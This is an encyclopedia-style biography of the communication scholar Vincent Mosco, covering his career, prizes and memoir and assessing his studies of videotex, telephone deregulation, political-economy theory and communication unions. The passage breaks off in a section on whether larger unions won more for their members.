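# Vincent Mosco, political economist of communication

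## Education, academic posts and honours

Vincent Mosco (July 23, 1948 – February 9, 2024) was an American-Canadian sociologist. He studied who owns, controls and profits from communication technology. He taught for more than thirty years, first in the United States and then in Canada, and wrote or edited 27 books. *The Political Economy of Communication* and *The Digital Sublime* are the best known.

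Mosco's field, the political economy of communication, is the study of how power, ownership and labour shape the making, distribution and use of media and information. A political economist of communication looking at a household's internet bill would ask how many companies offer service on that street, who owns them, what the regulator lets them charge, and what they pay the technicians who repair the lines.

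Commodification, a term Mosco used throughout his work, means turning something people value for its use into a product for sale. People watch a hockey game on free television because they like hockey, and the broadcaster earns money by selling their attention to advertisers. Christian Fuchs explains in *Vincent Mosco's Critical-Humanist Political Economy of Communication* that Mosco applied the word to content, audiences and people's capacity to work. Fuchs, a media scholar who edited two books on Marx with Mosco, wrote the essay as a tribute after Mosco's death.

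Most accounts of Mosco's life come from Mosco himself, his family or his friends, and some of them are copies. Queen's University, Carleton University and Simon Fraser University all posted the same obituary, which the family wrote and which Simon Fraser took from Carleton's website, so the three notices count as one source. The family was well placed to write it, since it includes Catherine McKercher, Mosco's wife and frequent co-author, who shared his life from the late 1970s on. Most of the exact dates come from Fuchs and from an unsigned reference entry, *Mosco, Vincent 1948–*, and these disagree in two places.

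### Education

Mosco grew up in a tenement on Mulberry Street in Manhattan's Little Italy. His father was a lithographer and his mother a homemaker, and Fuchs describes them as working-class Italian immigrants. His family wrote that he was determined to escape poverty and saw education as the way to do it.

Mosco won a place at Regis High School in New York by competitive exam, then attended Georgetown University in Washington, where he earned a BA in 1970. According to ACMEBoston's *Vincent Mosco on Media Research and Activism* (2006), a note accompanying a podcast interview, he graduated summa cum laude and belonged to Phi Beta Kappa, the American honour society for undergraduates.

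Mosco went directly from Georgetown into Harvard's doctoral programme in sociology, with a National Science Foundation fellowship from 1970 to 1973. Daniel Bell, the sociologist known for arguing that advanced economies were moving from goods to services and knowledge, supervised him. His dissertation was a comparative study of how the United States regulates broadcasting, and he received his PhD in 1975.

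### Lowell, Georgetown and Temple

Mosco's first academic post was in Lowell, Massachusetts, where he was an assistant professor of sociology and chaired the department. Fuchs dates the post from 1973 to 1977, but *Mosco, Vincent 1948–* lists it as beginning in 1975, alongside a two-year postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard.

Mosco could plausibly have started at Lowell in either 1973 or 1975. His fellowship ended in 1973, when a graduate student would start looking for a salary. He received his doctorate in 1975, the year the University of Lowell was formed. According to UMass Lowell's *The Legacy of Former Chancellor William T. Hogan*, the university was created by merging Lowell Technological Institute with Lowell State College, and it joined the University of Massachusetts only in 1991. If Mosco started in 1973, he must therefore have joined one of the two older colleges. A compiler using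 the later name could easily have dated the job from the merger, in which case 1973 would be the year he was hired and 1975 the year his college became part of the University of Lowell.

That is a guess, though, and the starting year remains unknown, because the obituary gives no dates for Lowell. The appendix to Mosco's memoir, *Critical Communication*, appears to be a bibliography rather than a record of posts, judging by the contents list on the e-book site Perlego.

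Mosco held several government research posts, including one at the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy in 1977–78. There he met McKercher, then a Washington correspondent for The Canadian Press, a news agency. They married in 1980. He returned to Georgetown as an associate professor of sociology from 1978 to 1981. Before leaving the United States, he moved to Temple University in Philadelphia, where he was an associate professor of communications until 1984.

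### The move to Canada

In 1984 Mosco joined the sociology department at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. According to his family, he and McKercher moved to Canada with their young children because they were disturbed by the United States' turn to the right under Ronald Reagan.

This explanation has only one source, no matter how many university websites repeat it. *Queen's remembers Professor Emeritus Vincent Mosco* (2024), the university's own news article, otherwise follows the obituary closely but gives only the year and department of the move. There is no particular reason to doubt the family, who would know. Still, people explaining a move forty years later tend to pick the reason that best fits the life that followed. McKercher's work for a Canadian news agency would also have made Canada an easier choice for this couple than for most Americans unhappy with Reagan.

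The sources also disagree about how long Mosco stayed at Queen's. Fuchs ends his first stay in 1986, while *Mosco, Vincent 1948–* lists him as associate professor until 1987 and full professor from 1987 to 1989. Both have him starting at Carleton University in 1989, so Fuchs's dates leave three years with no university post. Mosco consulted for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and for Canada's communications ministry in those years, but professors often do such work while holding a university post.

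The longer stay would make his career more continuous and is perhaps the likelier of the two. But the entry was not carefully compiled. It calls Mosco "Victor" in its list of sources, gives his co-editor Dan Schiller's first name as "Dean", and shows the Carleton job continuing after he had returned to Queen's. According to the university's news article, Mosco arrived in 1984 and later moved to Carleton, but it doesn't give the year he left.

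Anne Craig wrote in *Dynamic duo lauded for decades of research* (2014) that McKercher was retiring after nearly three decades of teaching journalism at Carleton. She would therefore have started there in the second half of the 1980s, quite possibly before Mosco did, which fits either version.

### Carleton, the research chair and Fudan

Mosco taught in Carleton's School of Journalism and Communication from 1989 to 2003. The reference entry calls him a professor of journalism, but Carleton, probably the better source, calls him a former communication professor in a line above the family's obituary. According to Fuchs, he was also a visiting research professor at Harvard in 1993–94 and chaired the political economy section of the International Association for Media and Communication Research from 1989 to 1994.

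In 2003 Mosco returned to Queen's as Canada Research Chair in Communication and Society, a professorship funded by the federal government. Universities nominate researchers for these chairs and outside scholars review the nominations, so the appointment is some evidence of his standing beyond his own department. He held the chair until he retired in 2011. By then he was also head of the sociology department, according to Craig, a communications officer at Queen's. The university made him professor emeritus.

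His output changed little after he retired. In 2006 ACMEBoston credited him with 13 books, five as author and eight as editor or co-editor. In 2024 his family counted 27. If both counts are right, more than half of his books appeared after he was 57, many of them with co-editors.

In 2016 Fudan University in Shanghai appointed him distinguished professor at the New Media Centre of its journalism school. In *Vincent Mosco*, an author's note for booksellers, he wrote that *The Political Economy of Communication* was on many course lists in China and that he visited regularly to lecture and do research. He considered a lecture on media democracy in Beijing's Great Hall of the People probably the most profound experience of his working life. Chinese course lists would be better evidence of his reach than his own account.

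He died suddenly in Orlando, Florida, on February 9, 2024, aged 75.

### Honours

Prizes from a scholar's own field are good evidence that colleagues read the work and thought well of it, but weak evidence that the work is correct, because the voters usually share the winner's assumptions about which questions matter and what counts as an answer. The strength of the evidence also depends a good deal on who gave the prize.

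In 2004 Mosco received the Dallas W. Smythe Award for outstanding achievement in communication research from the Union for Democratic Communications, a North American association of critical media scholars. Fuchs credits Mosco, Janet Wasko and others with a decisive part in creating the association in 1981. Mosco had also co-edited a volume of essays in honour of Smythe, an earlier political economist of communication.

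*The Digital Sublime*, Mosco's book on the myths surrounding cyberspace, won the 2005 Olson Award for the outstanding book in rhetoric and cultural studies. Scholars of rhetoric work in a neighbouring field and have no special stake in political economy, so their approval is better evidence that the book persuaded readers who did not already agree with Mosco than an award from his own field would be. *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, named *To the Cloud*, his book on cloud computing and big data, an Outstanding Academic Title of 2014, which is weaker evidence of the same kind. Mosco's own author's note lists both honours.

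In 2014 Mosco and McKercher shared the Professional Freedom and Responsibility Award of the Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication, the American association of journalism teachers and media scholars. J-Source, a Canadian site for news about journalism, reported that the association would present the award in Montreal that August. Craig described it as an honour for journalists and media scholars who uphold freedom of expression, media accountability and public service.

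This is almost certainly the award given by the association's Cultural and Critical Studies Division. The name is the same, and Craig's list of past winners overlaps with the division's: Noam Chomsky, Bill Moyers and Studs Terkel are on both. In AEJMC's *CCS Notes* (2019), the division's newsletter, Jeanne Criswell sets out how it works. Members nominate candidates and then vote for one recipient a year. They look for dedication, courage, leadership or achievement in one or more of six areas:

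- free expression
- ethics
- media criticism and accountability
- racial, gender and cultural inclusiveness
- public service
- equal opportunities for students

The list does not include research as such. Mosco described the award as one for research and activism, and its other recipients included working journalists such as Molly Ivins and Nina Totenberg. The award is better read as recognition of how he and McKercher, as a couple, had used their scholarship in public, including in their joint work on communication workers and unions, than as an endorsement of any theory.

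The C. Edwin Baker Award, which Mosco received in 2019, is the broadest of his scholarly prizes. The International Communication Association gives it for work that has advanced research on media, markets and democracy or brought it to a wider audience, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Victor Pickard Awarded the C. Edwin Baker Award from the International Communication Association*. The estate of Baker, who was a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endowed the prize in 2010. Two of the association's divisions award it jointly, one for communication law and policy and the other for philosophy, theory and critique.

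Fuchs lists the prize as though Mosco had won it alone. The Centre for Free Expression's short profile, *Vincent Mosco*, lists him as a co-recipient. It is not unusual for scholars to share this award, as two did in 2025.

Mosco's remaining honour was for teaching, which none of his scholarly prizes was meant to assess. In 2000 the Carleton University Students' Association gave him its Teaching Excellence Award. According to his family, dozens of his graduate students went on to academic careers.

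### The memoir

Mosco finished his memoir, *Critical Communication* (2025), just before he died. The University of Westminster Press' *New titles coming soon* (2024) announced it for January 23, 2025, free to read and download, and it appeared that month with a foreword by Dan Schiller.

Friends helped publish Mosco's memoir. The day after the announced date, Fuchs (2025), in *Vincent Mosco*, circulated the table of contents with endorsements from Wasko, Schiller and himself. All three had edited books with Mosco, and Fuchs also edits the series in which the memoir appeared. Their praise is no doubt sincere, but it is not an independent review.

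The first half of the book is chronological. Chapter 1, "From Mulberry Street to Park Avenue", begins on the tenement street. Chapter 2, on Georgetown and Harvard, is subtitled "Learning the Canon/Challenging the Canon", so by the end of his life Mosco was presenting his education as partly an argument with what his teachers taught. The next chapters cover a "Mill Town University", presumably Lowell, and the Executive Office of the President, and Chapter 6 is "Oh Canada!". From Chapter 7 onward, the chapter titles refer to his research on political economy, the digital sublime, labour, Marx and the internet.

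Mosco's memoir is the best available source for what he wanted and how he understood his choices, including the choice to leave the United States. It is a weaker source for dates, since he wrote about some of these jobs nearly fifty years after he held them. A personnel file would be more reliable for the year he started at Lowell or the length of his first stay at Queen's.

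## The policy studies that led Mosco to information technology

In February 1993 Mosco told Alternate Routes (1993), a journal edited by graduate students at Carleton, that Daniel Bell, his supervisor at Harvard, had "sparked" his interest in communication and information technology. Mosco nonetheless spent years criticising Bell's best-known idea.

### Bell's post-industrial society

Bell published *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* in 1973, while Mosco was his student. He argued that most people in the richest economies now worked in services such as health, education, research and administration rather than in farming or manufacturing, and that theoretical knowledge was taking the central place that machinery and capital had held in industrial society. Nineteenth-century inventors could improve a product by tinkering, without much science, but an electronics firm in 1973 depended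 on physics. Bell therefore expected scientists, engineers and planners to gain influence and property to matter less.

Mosco disagreed with the part of Bell's argument about power. Bell treated knowledge as a rival to property, but Mosco thought companies were turning knowledge into property. If a company can own a database and charge for every search, knowledge work can spread through the whole economy without weakening owners.

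There is some independent evidence that Bell taught communication as a subject. In John and Jin (2021), the historian Richard John recalls sitting in on Bell's Harvard course on the sociology of communications, which included several lectures on the break-up of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. But the break-up was in the news in the early 1980s, so John probably heard these lectures well after Mosco had left.

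In Tracy's interview *On Mosco Street* (2006), conducted in 2004, Mosco described Bell's course on Marxism. He called it mainly an attack on Marx, "though thoughtfully rendered", and Bell a brilliant lecturer who resented what Marx had done to his life. Bell had been a teenage radical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daniel Bell dies at 91; sociologist wrote about 'post-industrial' society* (2011). Mosco had already read Marx's *The German Ideology* at Georgetown with the historian Hisham Sharabi, and at Harvard he found many students who wanted a Marxian analysis of society.

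Mosco gave these interviews about twenty and thirty years after he studied under Bell. They are reliable enough evidence of who taught him and what they argued about, especially when he is crediting an opponent, but much weaker evidence of why he turned to information technology. He may well have remembered a famous teacher more vividly than a series of research jobs that may have mattered just as much.

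### From Harvard to Washington

Harvard's Program on Information Resources Policy, a research group led by the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, published Mosco's dissertation in 1975 as *The Regulation of Broadcasting in the United States*. Mosco still held a research position with the program in 1993, and Harvard published two more of his reports, both on computer communication, in 1994 and 1995.

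Mosco spent 1977–78 at the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy (OTP), whose purpose he would later criticise at length. The economist Bruce Owen had explained that purpose to the office's director in a 1973 memo, *Your Request for Memorandum Justifying OTP's Inclusion*. He wrote that the executive branch needed one place to form policy toward the communications industries, including AT&T, then the world's largest public utility. According to Clemson University, the office's task was to remove burdensome regulation and open American telecommunications to markets.

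The Carter administration moved the office's work to the Commerce Department in 1978, and Mosco became a consultant to its successor, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in 1980–81. In October 1980 the department published a report by Bloom, Hanson and colleagues (1980) describing videotex, a family of services that sent pages of text and graphics to a television set over telephone lines, cable or broadcast channels. There is no evidence that Mosco worked on the report, but he was advising the government on telecommunications at about the time its engineers were writing about videotex, and he published a book on the subject two years later. His work in Washington may have influenced his move from broadcasting to computers as much as Bell did.

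He continued to receive invitations despite his criticism of the industry. OTA's *Critical Connections*, a study of communication policy for the US Congress, lists him among its outside experts, along with AT&T's director of public affairs and a union official from the AFL-CIO.

### *Broadcasting in the United States*

Mosco turned the Harvard report into a short book, *Broadcasting in the United States: Innovative Challenge and Organizational Control* (1979). American regulation at the time offered many examples of both challenge and control. For instance, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted what pay-cable systems could show, to keep popular programmes on free television. A federal appeals court struck those rules down in March 1977, as Erwin Krasnow recounts in *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation* (1982).

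Mosco ended the book by calling for a study of nationalisation, an idea far outside the Washington debate. Thomas Streeter, in *Inside The Beltway As An Interpretive Community*, describes broadcast policy as the work of a community of lobbyists, lawyers and officials who rarely questioned whether advertising should pay for broadcasting. Congress was moving in the opposite direction from Mosco. In June 1978 Lionel Van Deerlin and Lou Frey, the leaders of the House communications subcommittee, introduced a 217-page bill to abolish the FCC and let government intervene only where market forces fell short.

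Mosco later described the view of policy he was arguing against, which he called pluralism, in *Teaching Telecommunications Policy, Critically* (1985). In this view, many groups bargain, none dominates, and a group that loses today can win tomorrow. He recommended Krasnow's book as a very good statement of pluralism. Mosco instead asked what business and government had settled before a public hearing opened, and why large companies needed the result. He argued that control of telecommunications let these companies run operations around the world from one centre.

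According to Krasnow's account of the 1978 bill, the subcommittee held thirty-three days of hearings with 484 witnesses, though most of them spoke only to Van Deerlin and Frey. The two men also met advisory groups made up entirely of industry representatives, and Van Deerlin assured broadcasters that no bill they opposed could pass. Citizens' groups complained that the bill contained none of the reforms they had asked for. Andrew Schwartzman of the Media Access Project expected the bill to get worse, because groups like his were "outgunned" in the later stages of lobbying.

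This example supports Mosco's argument well, but the companies were divided. Television stations opposed a proposed fee for using the airwaves, while an association of radio stations backed the bill. AT&T objected to selling its equipment maker, and the cable companies feared competition from AT&T. The bill never passed. Policy in this case does look like bargaining, though among industries and with the public mostly left out.

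### *Pushbutton Fantasies*

Mosco had no formal training in communication studies. He told Tracy that he met the field's critical researchers, including Dallas Smythe, at a workshop in Urbana, Illinois, in March 1979, on a weekend he remembered well because of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. His next book was more openly Marxian. Fuchs points to a passage where Mosco quotes Marx on the worker as "an appendage of the machine" and argues that digital automation continued the degradation of work.

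*Pushbutton Fantasies* (1982) is about videotex, meaning interactive services that joined computers, telephone lines and screens. Forecasters expected people to use it to learn, work, bank and shop from home. Mosco compared four optimistic accounts of the technology with the record of who owned the systems and who used them.

He also compared countries. In France, the state telephone administration built the network and lent households a terminal for free. Canada's federal communications department developed a system called Telidon. In the United States, private companies took the lead, including the newspaper chain Knight-Ridder, which offered a service called Viewtron in Florida.

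A comparison like this is a good answer to the view that technology develops on its own path, because it keeps the technology roughly constant and varies the owner. Mosco used the same argument in class. He told students that the Romans knew the principles of steam power and used it to open temple doors. It took 1,700 years and a different kind of society before industry used steam.

The later history of videotex supports part of his case. The French network, Minitel, reached millions of homes and ran until 2012, whereas Viewtron closed in 1986. But Telidon was also a public project, and it never reached a mass market. The free terminals probably explain more of the French success than public ownership does, although a private company would have been unlikely to give away so many.

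Public ownership didn't make information free either. French users paid for many Minitel services by the minute, through their telephone bills. Erotic chat became one of the most popular uses, which nobody could have predicted just from knowing who owned the system.

Mosco knew that ownership and pricing records can show who controls a service and who pays for it, but contain very little about what it is like to use. In his 1985 article he admitted that researchers barely knew what it meant to watch five hours of television a day, let alone to conduct most of one's life from the living room. He worried that people would become isolated at home, but presented this as speculation that might get students thinking.

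### *The Pay-per Society*

*The Pay-per Society* (1989) took its title from phrases Mosco kept hearing, such as pay-per-view television, pay-per-call telephone service and pay-per-keystroke office work. Advertisers spoke of paying "per body" for an audience.

These had measurement in common. A broadcaster using an ordinary television transmitter cannot tell who is watching, so it has to depend on advertising for its income. A cable company knows which homes it has connected and can charge them by the month. Once it can scramble individual channels, it can charge for each one, and once viewers can order a single film, it can charge for that film. Mosco told Alternate Routes that television was going through these stages in order and was now moving toward full pay-per-view.

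By 1985, Mosco had seen that charging for each use of information would widen the gap between people who could afford it and people who could not, since a library book or a television programme might come to have an exact price. He had also seen that the records needed for billing would be valuable to companies that wanted customer profiles, and to police and welfare agencies.

The forecast about records has held up better than the one about prices. Companies now collect far more detail about what people read and watch than a cable operator could in 1989. But customers disliked being metered, and flat monthly fees became standard in several large markets. America Online stopped charging most of its subscribers by the hour in 1996, and the big video streaming services grew by selling unlimited viewing. Metering was less central than Mosco expected, but his concern about access still applies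 because a flat fee also shuts out people who cannot pay it.

Ownership records were more useful for tracing who was behind a product. In the book, Mosco repeated a story about Keith Richards of the Rolling Stones, who was indignant to learn that money the band earned for Decca Records had gone into radar for American bombers over North Vietnam. He used the story in his classes for years, and students who began by identifying with Richards often ended up indignant too.

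He made a similar argument about Hollywood. The geographers Susan Christopherson and Michael Storper had found that the old studios were giving way to many small, specialised firms. Mosco accepted that independent producers were multiplying but denied that this made power less concentrated. The studios belonged to larger groups such as Sony and Time Warner, and they controlled distribution, which films needed to reach cinemas and often to get financing. He said independents even helped the studios by taking on production, the riskiest part of the business.

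### Porat's information sector

Mosco had the same complaint about the statistics behind the "information age". In a doctoral thesis at Stanford in the 1970s, Marc Porat had measured how much of the American economy consisted of producing and handling information. Mosco told Alternate Routes that Porat's "information sector" grouped chief executives of multinational companies with check-out clerks.

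The sector could grow from 40 to 50 percent of a country's jobs because firms hired many engineers or because supermarkets hired many cashiers. The total would be the same either way, but Bell's prediction that knowledge would bring influence might look plausible in the first case and absurd in the second.

This is a fair objection to using Porat's total as evidence about power. It is less fair to Porat, who was measuring the size of an activity and so was right to count clerks who process information. Mosco also overstated the thesis's importance when he called it the major research behind the general use of the term "post-industrialism". Bell's book came out several years before Porat finished his thesis, so Bell's original argument cannot have depended on it. Mosco did not object to broad categories on principle. In 2008 he and McKercher defended a very wide definition of knowledge worker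 because it would help unions organise.

### Who paid for telephone deregulation

Mosco called deregulation a euphemism. He told Alternate Routes that every government that had tried it ended up with more regulation, and that Canada's regulator, the CRTC, expected to hire more staff in order to deregulate. Regulators' aim had changed from keeping a telephone within reach of every household to managing competition between a dominant company and one or two rivals, mainly, in his view, for the benefit of banks, insurers and other heavy users.

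His case depends on how regulators divide the cost of the line from a house to the telephone exchange. The line carries both local and long-distance calls, and it costs about the same whichever the household makes. Suppose it costs $20 a month. If the regulator assigns $8 of that to long-distance service, local customers pay $12. If the regulator assigns all of it to local service, they pay $20, which is two-thirds more, even though the cost of the line hasn't changed.

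Supporters of the change said that long-distance callers had been subsidising local ones and that prices should follow costs. Mosco replied that nobody could say what a local call cost without first deciding how to divide the cost of the line between local and long-distance calls, and that this decision reflected political strength. He quoted Oettinger, who had called cost regulation a "fairy tale".

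Mosco was right that how to divide the cost of the telephone line between local and long-distance service is a choice, but some choices can be better than others. An economist could answer that a household causes this cost by subscribing, however many calls it makes, so a monthly charge should cover it. Adding the cost to long-distance prices discourages calls that cost very little to carry. Mosco's stronger point was that lower long-distance prices help people who make many long-distance calls, while poorer households depended more on local service.

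The figures he gave in 1993 were large:

- Twenty percent of customers made eighty percent of long-distance calls.
- Local telephone prices in the United States had risen by 100 to 200 percent in seven or eight years, depending on the jurisdiction.
- More than ninety percent of American households still had a telephone, but only because every state had introduced some form of subsidy for the poor.

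Mosco cited no source for any of these. American consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so even the bottom of his range would be a steep increase after inflation. But long-distance prices were falling, and a family with relatives across the country might have paid less overall. A fair test would need to compare total telephone bills across income groups.

By his last figure, nine households in ten kept their telephones, but Mosco objected that the poor now had to pass a means test for a service he thought they should have as citizens.

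Vanda Rideout, a doctoral candidate at Carleton, reached a similar conclusion about Canada in the same issue of the journal, arguing that CRTC decisions favoured financial institutions and large business users. Her paper provides only modest support because she and Mosco worked at the same university.

### Dan Schiller and the North American trade agreements

Mosco's view of where these developments were heading came partly from Dan Schiller, a historian of communication who later taught at the University of Illinois. Schiller's *Telematics and Government* came out in 1982 from the same publisher as *Pushbutton Fantasies*, and a journal covered the two together in *Bookreviews*. Mosco made Schiller's book required reading in his telecommunications course and cited it to explain that multinational companies wanted advanced networks so they could expand abroad without giving up central control.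 In 1993 he borrowed Schiller's phrase "global grid" for the network those companies were building, and asked who would control it and what they would charge.

Mosco also studied trade agreements. The Canada–US Free Trade Agreement, in force since 1989, separated basic telephone service from "enhanced" services such as data transmission and electronic mail. Enhanced services were still a small part of the business, but they were the part that was growing, and Mosco argued that the agreement took them away from national regulators. The agreement also exempted culture, but he considered the exemption nearly worthless because the next clause let either country retaliate with measures of "equivalent commercial effect".

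Mosco's most serious charge was that the agreement made it impossible for Canada to create a public institution for computer communication, a new version of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation that would serve every household, including those that could not pay. In fact, the agreement allowed either government to set up a new monopoly, provided that it notified and consulted the other and tried to limit the damage to the other's trade benefits. These conditions would have made a public network slower and possibly more expensive to create, and a cautious government might have dropped the idea.

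Much of what Mosco said in the interview about the North American Free Trade Agreement, which extended these principles to Mexico, was a forecast, because the agreement had not yet taken effect. He and Schiller returned to the subject in *Continental Order?* (2001), a collection of essays they edited on how the communication and information industries of the three countries were becoming a single market. By then the agreement had been in force for seven years, and the contributors could examine how companies and governments had used it.

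## Theory and the study of communication workers

Mosco's early books mostly dealt with one industry or technology at a time. In *The Political Economy of Communication* (1996; revised second edition, 2009), he set out the general method behind that work. Fuchs first learned the field from the book as a doctoral student. It also appeared in Chinese, Korean and Spanish translations.

### *The Political Economy of Communication*

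In *The Political Economy of Communication*, Mosco defined political economy in terms of power over resources. He also offered a much broader definition, "the study of control and survival in social life", which Dallas Smythe had suggested to him. The broader definition could also apply to social animals such as bees, and Mosco admitted that it could lead researchers to overlook what is distinctive about people.

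He then named four commitments. Political economists study history to explain how societies change, and they study society as a whole instead of separating the economy from politics and culture. The third commitment, moral philosophy, is a concern with the values behind people's behaviour and behind efforts to change it. For Mosco, those values included extending democracy to the economy and the media. The fourth, praxis, means joining research to action meant to change society. Such action need not be left-wing or even humane. One of Mosco's examples is Thomas Malthus, who he says supported open sewers because disease would keep the population down.

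Fuchs traces the four commitments to an essay by Graham Murdock and Peter Golding, two British media scholars. In his overview chapter, Mosco presents them as qualities that all schools of political economy tend to share. This is hard to reconcile with his own list of schools, which includes free-market thinkers such as George Stigler and Ronald Coase. By his account, these thinkers applied mainstream economics to the rest of social life, yet he also writes that mainstream economists had abandoned all four commitments. The commitments describe the critical tradition Mosco belonged to much better than they describe political economy in general.

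The rest of the scheme consists of three processes: commodification, spatialisation and structuration. Mosco preferred processes to a list of institutions because companies and governments keep changing. Spatialisation means overcoming the limits of distance. Structuration, a term he adapted from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, is the way people create social structures, such as class, while those structures limit what they can do.

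When a user of a free video app posts a clip of her dog, the company runs advertising next to it, so the clip becomes a product. The company also records how long each person watches and sells advertisers access to people who like dogs, which makes the audience a product too. It pays moderators to check the clips. On this kind of work, Mosco followed Harry Braverman, who argued that managers take over the planning of a job and leave workers to carry out the tasks. That description fits moderators well, since they apply head office's rulebook to hundreds of clips a shift.

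Dallas Smythe argued in 1977 that audiences work for advertisers by paying attention, and political economists disputed this for years. Mosco thought the debate was useful because it led researchers to look at every business that advertises, not just media companies.

Spatialisation covers a company's ability to show the same clip in a hundred countries and to hire moderators where wages are low. It also covers growth by takeover, as when Google, a search company, bought YouTube in 2006.

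To study structuration, a political economist would ask who owns the app, who does the worst-paid work, and how gender and race affect the answers. Mosco wanted to define class by more than what people have, because workers also form a class by dealing with employers and organising among themselves. In 2023, content moderators in Nairobi, some of whom had checked posts for Facebook and TikTok through contractors, voted to form a union.

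The scheme helps researchers form questions but is of little use for prediction. Suppose viewers desert the app for a rival. The app may have shown too many advertisements, the rival may have expanded from abroad, or the app's best-known performers may have left over pay. Each explanation fits one of the three processes, and the scheme offers no way to choose between them. Mosco more or less accepted this, calling the processes "entry points" and writing that only specific research could establish how they affect one another. But this also means the scheme itself can hardly be wrong, so its value depends on the quality of the studies that use it.

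### Cultural studies and the place of power

Mosco was still writing the book when Alternate Routes interviewed him in 1993. He planned a chapter on cultural studies, a related approach whose followers study how people find meaning in programmes, texts and everyday life.

Mosco thought these scholars had been right to reject the rigid view that the economy determines everything else. They had also shown that ordinary people produce culture, and they had written about gender and race while political economists were mostly writing about class.

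His main objection was that they denied that any single thing explains society, but then exaggerated the importance of the individual's experience, tending to treat it as the key. He also complained that they had a simplistic idea of economics, and that they wrote too densely for most of the ordinary people who, in their own view, produce culture. That last complaint is fair, though his own textbook, which recommends a "realist, inclusive, constitutive, and critical epistemology," is also dense.

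The interviewers said that Angela McRobbie, a cultural studies scholar, had dismissed one of Mosco's favourite books, David Harvey's *The Condition of Postmodernity*, as "bad totalization", meaning that Harvey forced too much into one big picture. Mosco replied that the communication business really was becoming more unified. His examples were Citicorp, a bank that was one of the largest producers of video in the world, and AT&T, a telephone company that was also becoming a video and cable company.

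This is a good answer about companies, but it explains little about what a viewer makes of a film she has paid for, which is the question cultural studies scholars care about most. Mosco conceded that people experience information as more than a commodity, and he wanted political economists and cultural studies scholars to read each other more carefully. He recommended Bell's *The Cultural Contradictions of Capitalism* as one model for connecting economics with culture, although he didn't ask anyone to accept its conclusions.

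Mosco was conciliatory compared with some of his colleagues. In 1995 Robert McChesney asked whether there was any hope for cultural studies as a left-wing project. Bettig and Heresco write in *The History of Union for Democratic Communications through The Democratic Communiqué* (2013) that most members of the Union, which Mosco had helped to found, shared McChesney's views.

Political economists also disagree about what belongs at the centre of the field. Mosco put power there, but in his first footnote Fuchs cites James Curran as one who disagrees. Curran and two co-authors wrote in 1982 that political economists of the media study ownership and control, and believe that a media organisation's economic base largely determines what its messages mean. Fuchs objects that this leaves out workers and their struggles.

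The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because ownership is a form of power and Curran and his co-authors were summarising a view, not necessarily endorsing it. But the choice of definition affects what people study. A researcher using the narrower definition could write about the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) by examining its board, budget and programmes, while one using Mosco's would also have to examine its unions.

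### *The Laboring of Communication*

McKercher had been a reporter at the *Ottawa Journal* before she became a professor at Carleton. In *Newsworkers Unite* (2002), she described how the Newspaper Guild, the main union for American reporters and editors, joined the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a much larger union that began among telephone workers. She called such mergers labour convergence and thought them promising, though unfinished.

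She and Mosco took the idea further in *The Laboring of Communication* (2008), arguing that when newspapers, broadcasters and telephone companies merge, their workers' unions should merge too. Edge, a former Vancouver journalist, wrote in a review, *Media companies are converging so should unions*, that union membership had fallen since the early 1980s by about 22 percent in Canada and 40 percent in the United States.

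The couple used interviews and documents. Mosco (2008) also used them in *Trade unions and worker movements in the North American communications industries*, an article on the same trends. Besides the CWA, the couple studied Canada's Communications, Energy and Paperworkers Union, the two main American unions for screen actors and broadcast performers, and WashTech, which contract workers at Microsoft started. They also studied Union Network International (UNI), a global federation of unions representing more than 15 million workers.

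Their best example was the CBC. In 1999 its management asked the federal labour board to combine the unions it dealt with, which had once numbered as many as twelve. Edge writes that management hoped this would weaken them. Staff chose the Canadian Media Guild, part of the CWA, and the CBC locked them out in August 2005 (Edge's review gives 2004). The CWA provided almost $10 million in strike pay, and the staff held out for eight weeks. Their new agreement limited contract workers to 9.5 percent of the workforce and let those workers become permanent after four years.

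These are real gains, and the CWA's money helped win them, but it was probably not the only reason the CBC settled. The lockout ended just before the hockey season, when the corporation had an obvious reason to want its technicians back.

A dispute at the telephone company Telus fits the argument less well. Telus tried to confine the Telecommunications Workers Union to its wired telephone business, but the union persuaded the labour board to let it represent all the company's workers. Edge says the union then won a three-month strike in 2005. But Mosco and McKercher counted it among the less successful unions because it had stayed in one part of the industry. If Edge is right, a union that hadn't merged across the media did well in the same year as the CBC's staff.

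### Who counts as a knowledge worker

Mosco and McKercher set out three definitions of a knowledge worker, which Fuchs quotes:

- someone whose labour is "directly creative", such as a reporter
- someone who handles, distributes or conveys information, such as a librarian
- "anyone in the chain of producing and distributing knowledge products", which could include the driver who delivers the newspaper

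McKercher and Mosco chose the broadest definition of knowledge workers for a political reason. Small, divided unions had been weak against large companies, and a wide definition gave more people a reason to join the same union. Their edited collection, *Knowledge Workers in the Information Society* (2008), included journalists alongside animators, government employees and telephone workers.

David Hesmondhalgh and Sarah Baker objected in 2011 that such definitions lose sight of what is special about culture. A driver who delivers newspapers, for example, could just as well deliver bread. Fuchs replies that a narrow definition risks taking the politics out of the concept. Both points are reasonable, because people use the term for different purposes. Someone studying how newsrooms choose stories has little reason to include the driver, but someone organising a strike at the newspaper may badly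 need his support.

Mosco had criticised Marc Porat for putting chief executives and check-out clerks in one information sector. "Anyone in the chain" seems open to the same criticism, since it also includes the newspaper's publisher.

This objection applies only partly to a category meant for organising workers. The objection was to using Porat's total as evidence about power, whereas Mosco and McKercher were asking who could usefully join forces. Reporters and drivers can support each other's strikes even if their jobs and pay differ, but they can't reasonably form a union with the publisher they negotiate against.

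None of the definitions Fuchs quotes excludes managers. The argument for bigger unions implicitly excludes senior managers, and in his textbook Mosco followed Braverman in treating managers as part of capital or as its representatives. This excludes a publisher but doesn't settle the case of a night editor, who edits copy like her colleagues and also decides who works on Christmas Day. Unions differ on which managers they admit, and UNI has members in management. American labour law generally denies supervisors the right to bargain collectively. Mosco and McKercher's definition therefore meets the objection only with an added rule about authority over other workers.

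### Whether bigger unions won more

A union merger does not in itself show that members gained anything. Edge notes that an older theory of labour relations favoured small craft unions because they were more cohesive and could hold out longer. If forty press operators can stop a newspaper from being published, they may do better alone than in a union with four hundred clerks who want a share of the raise.

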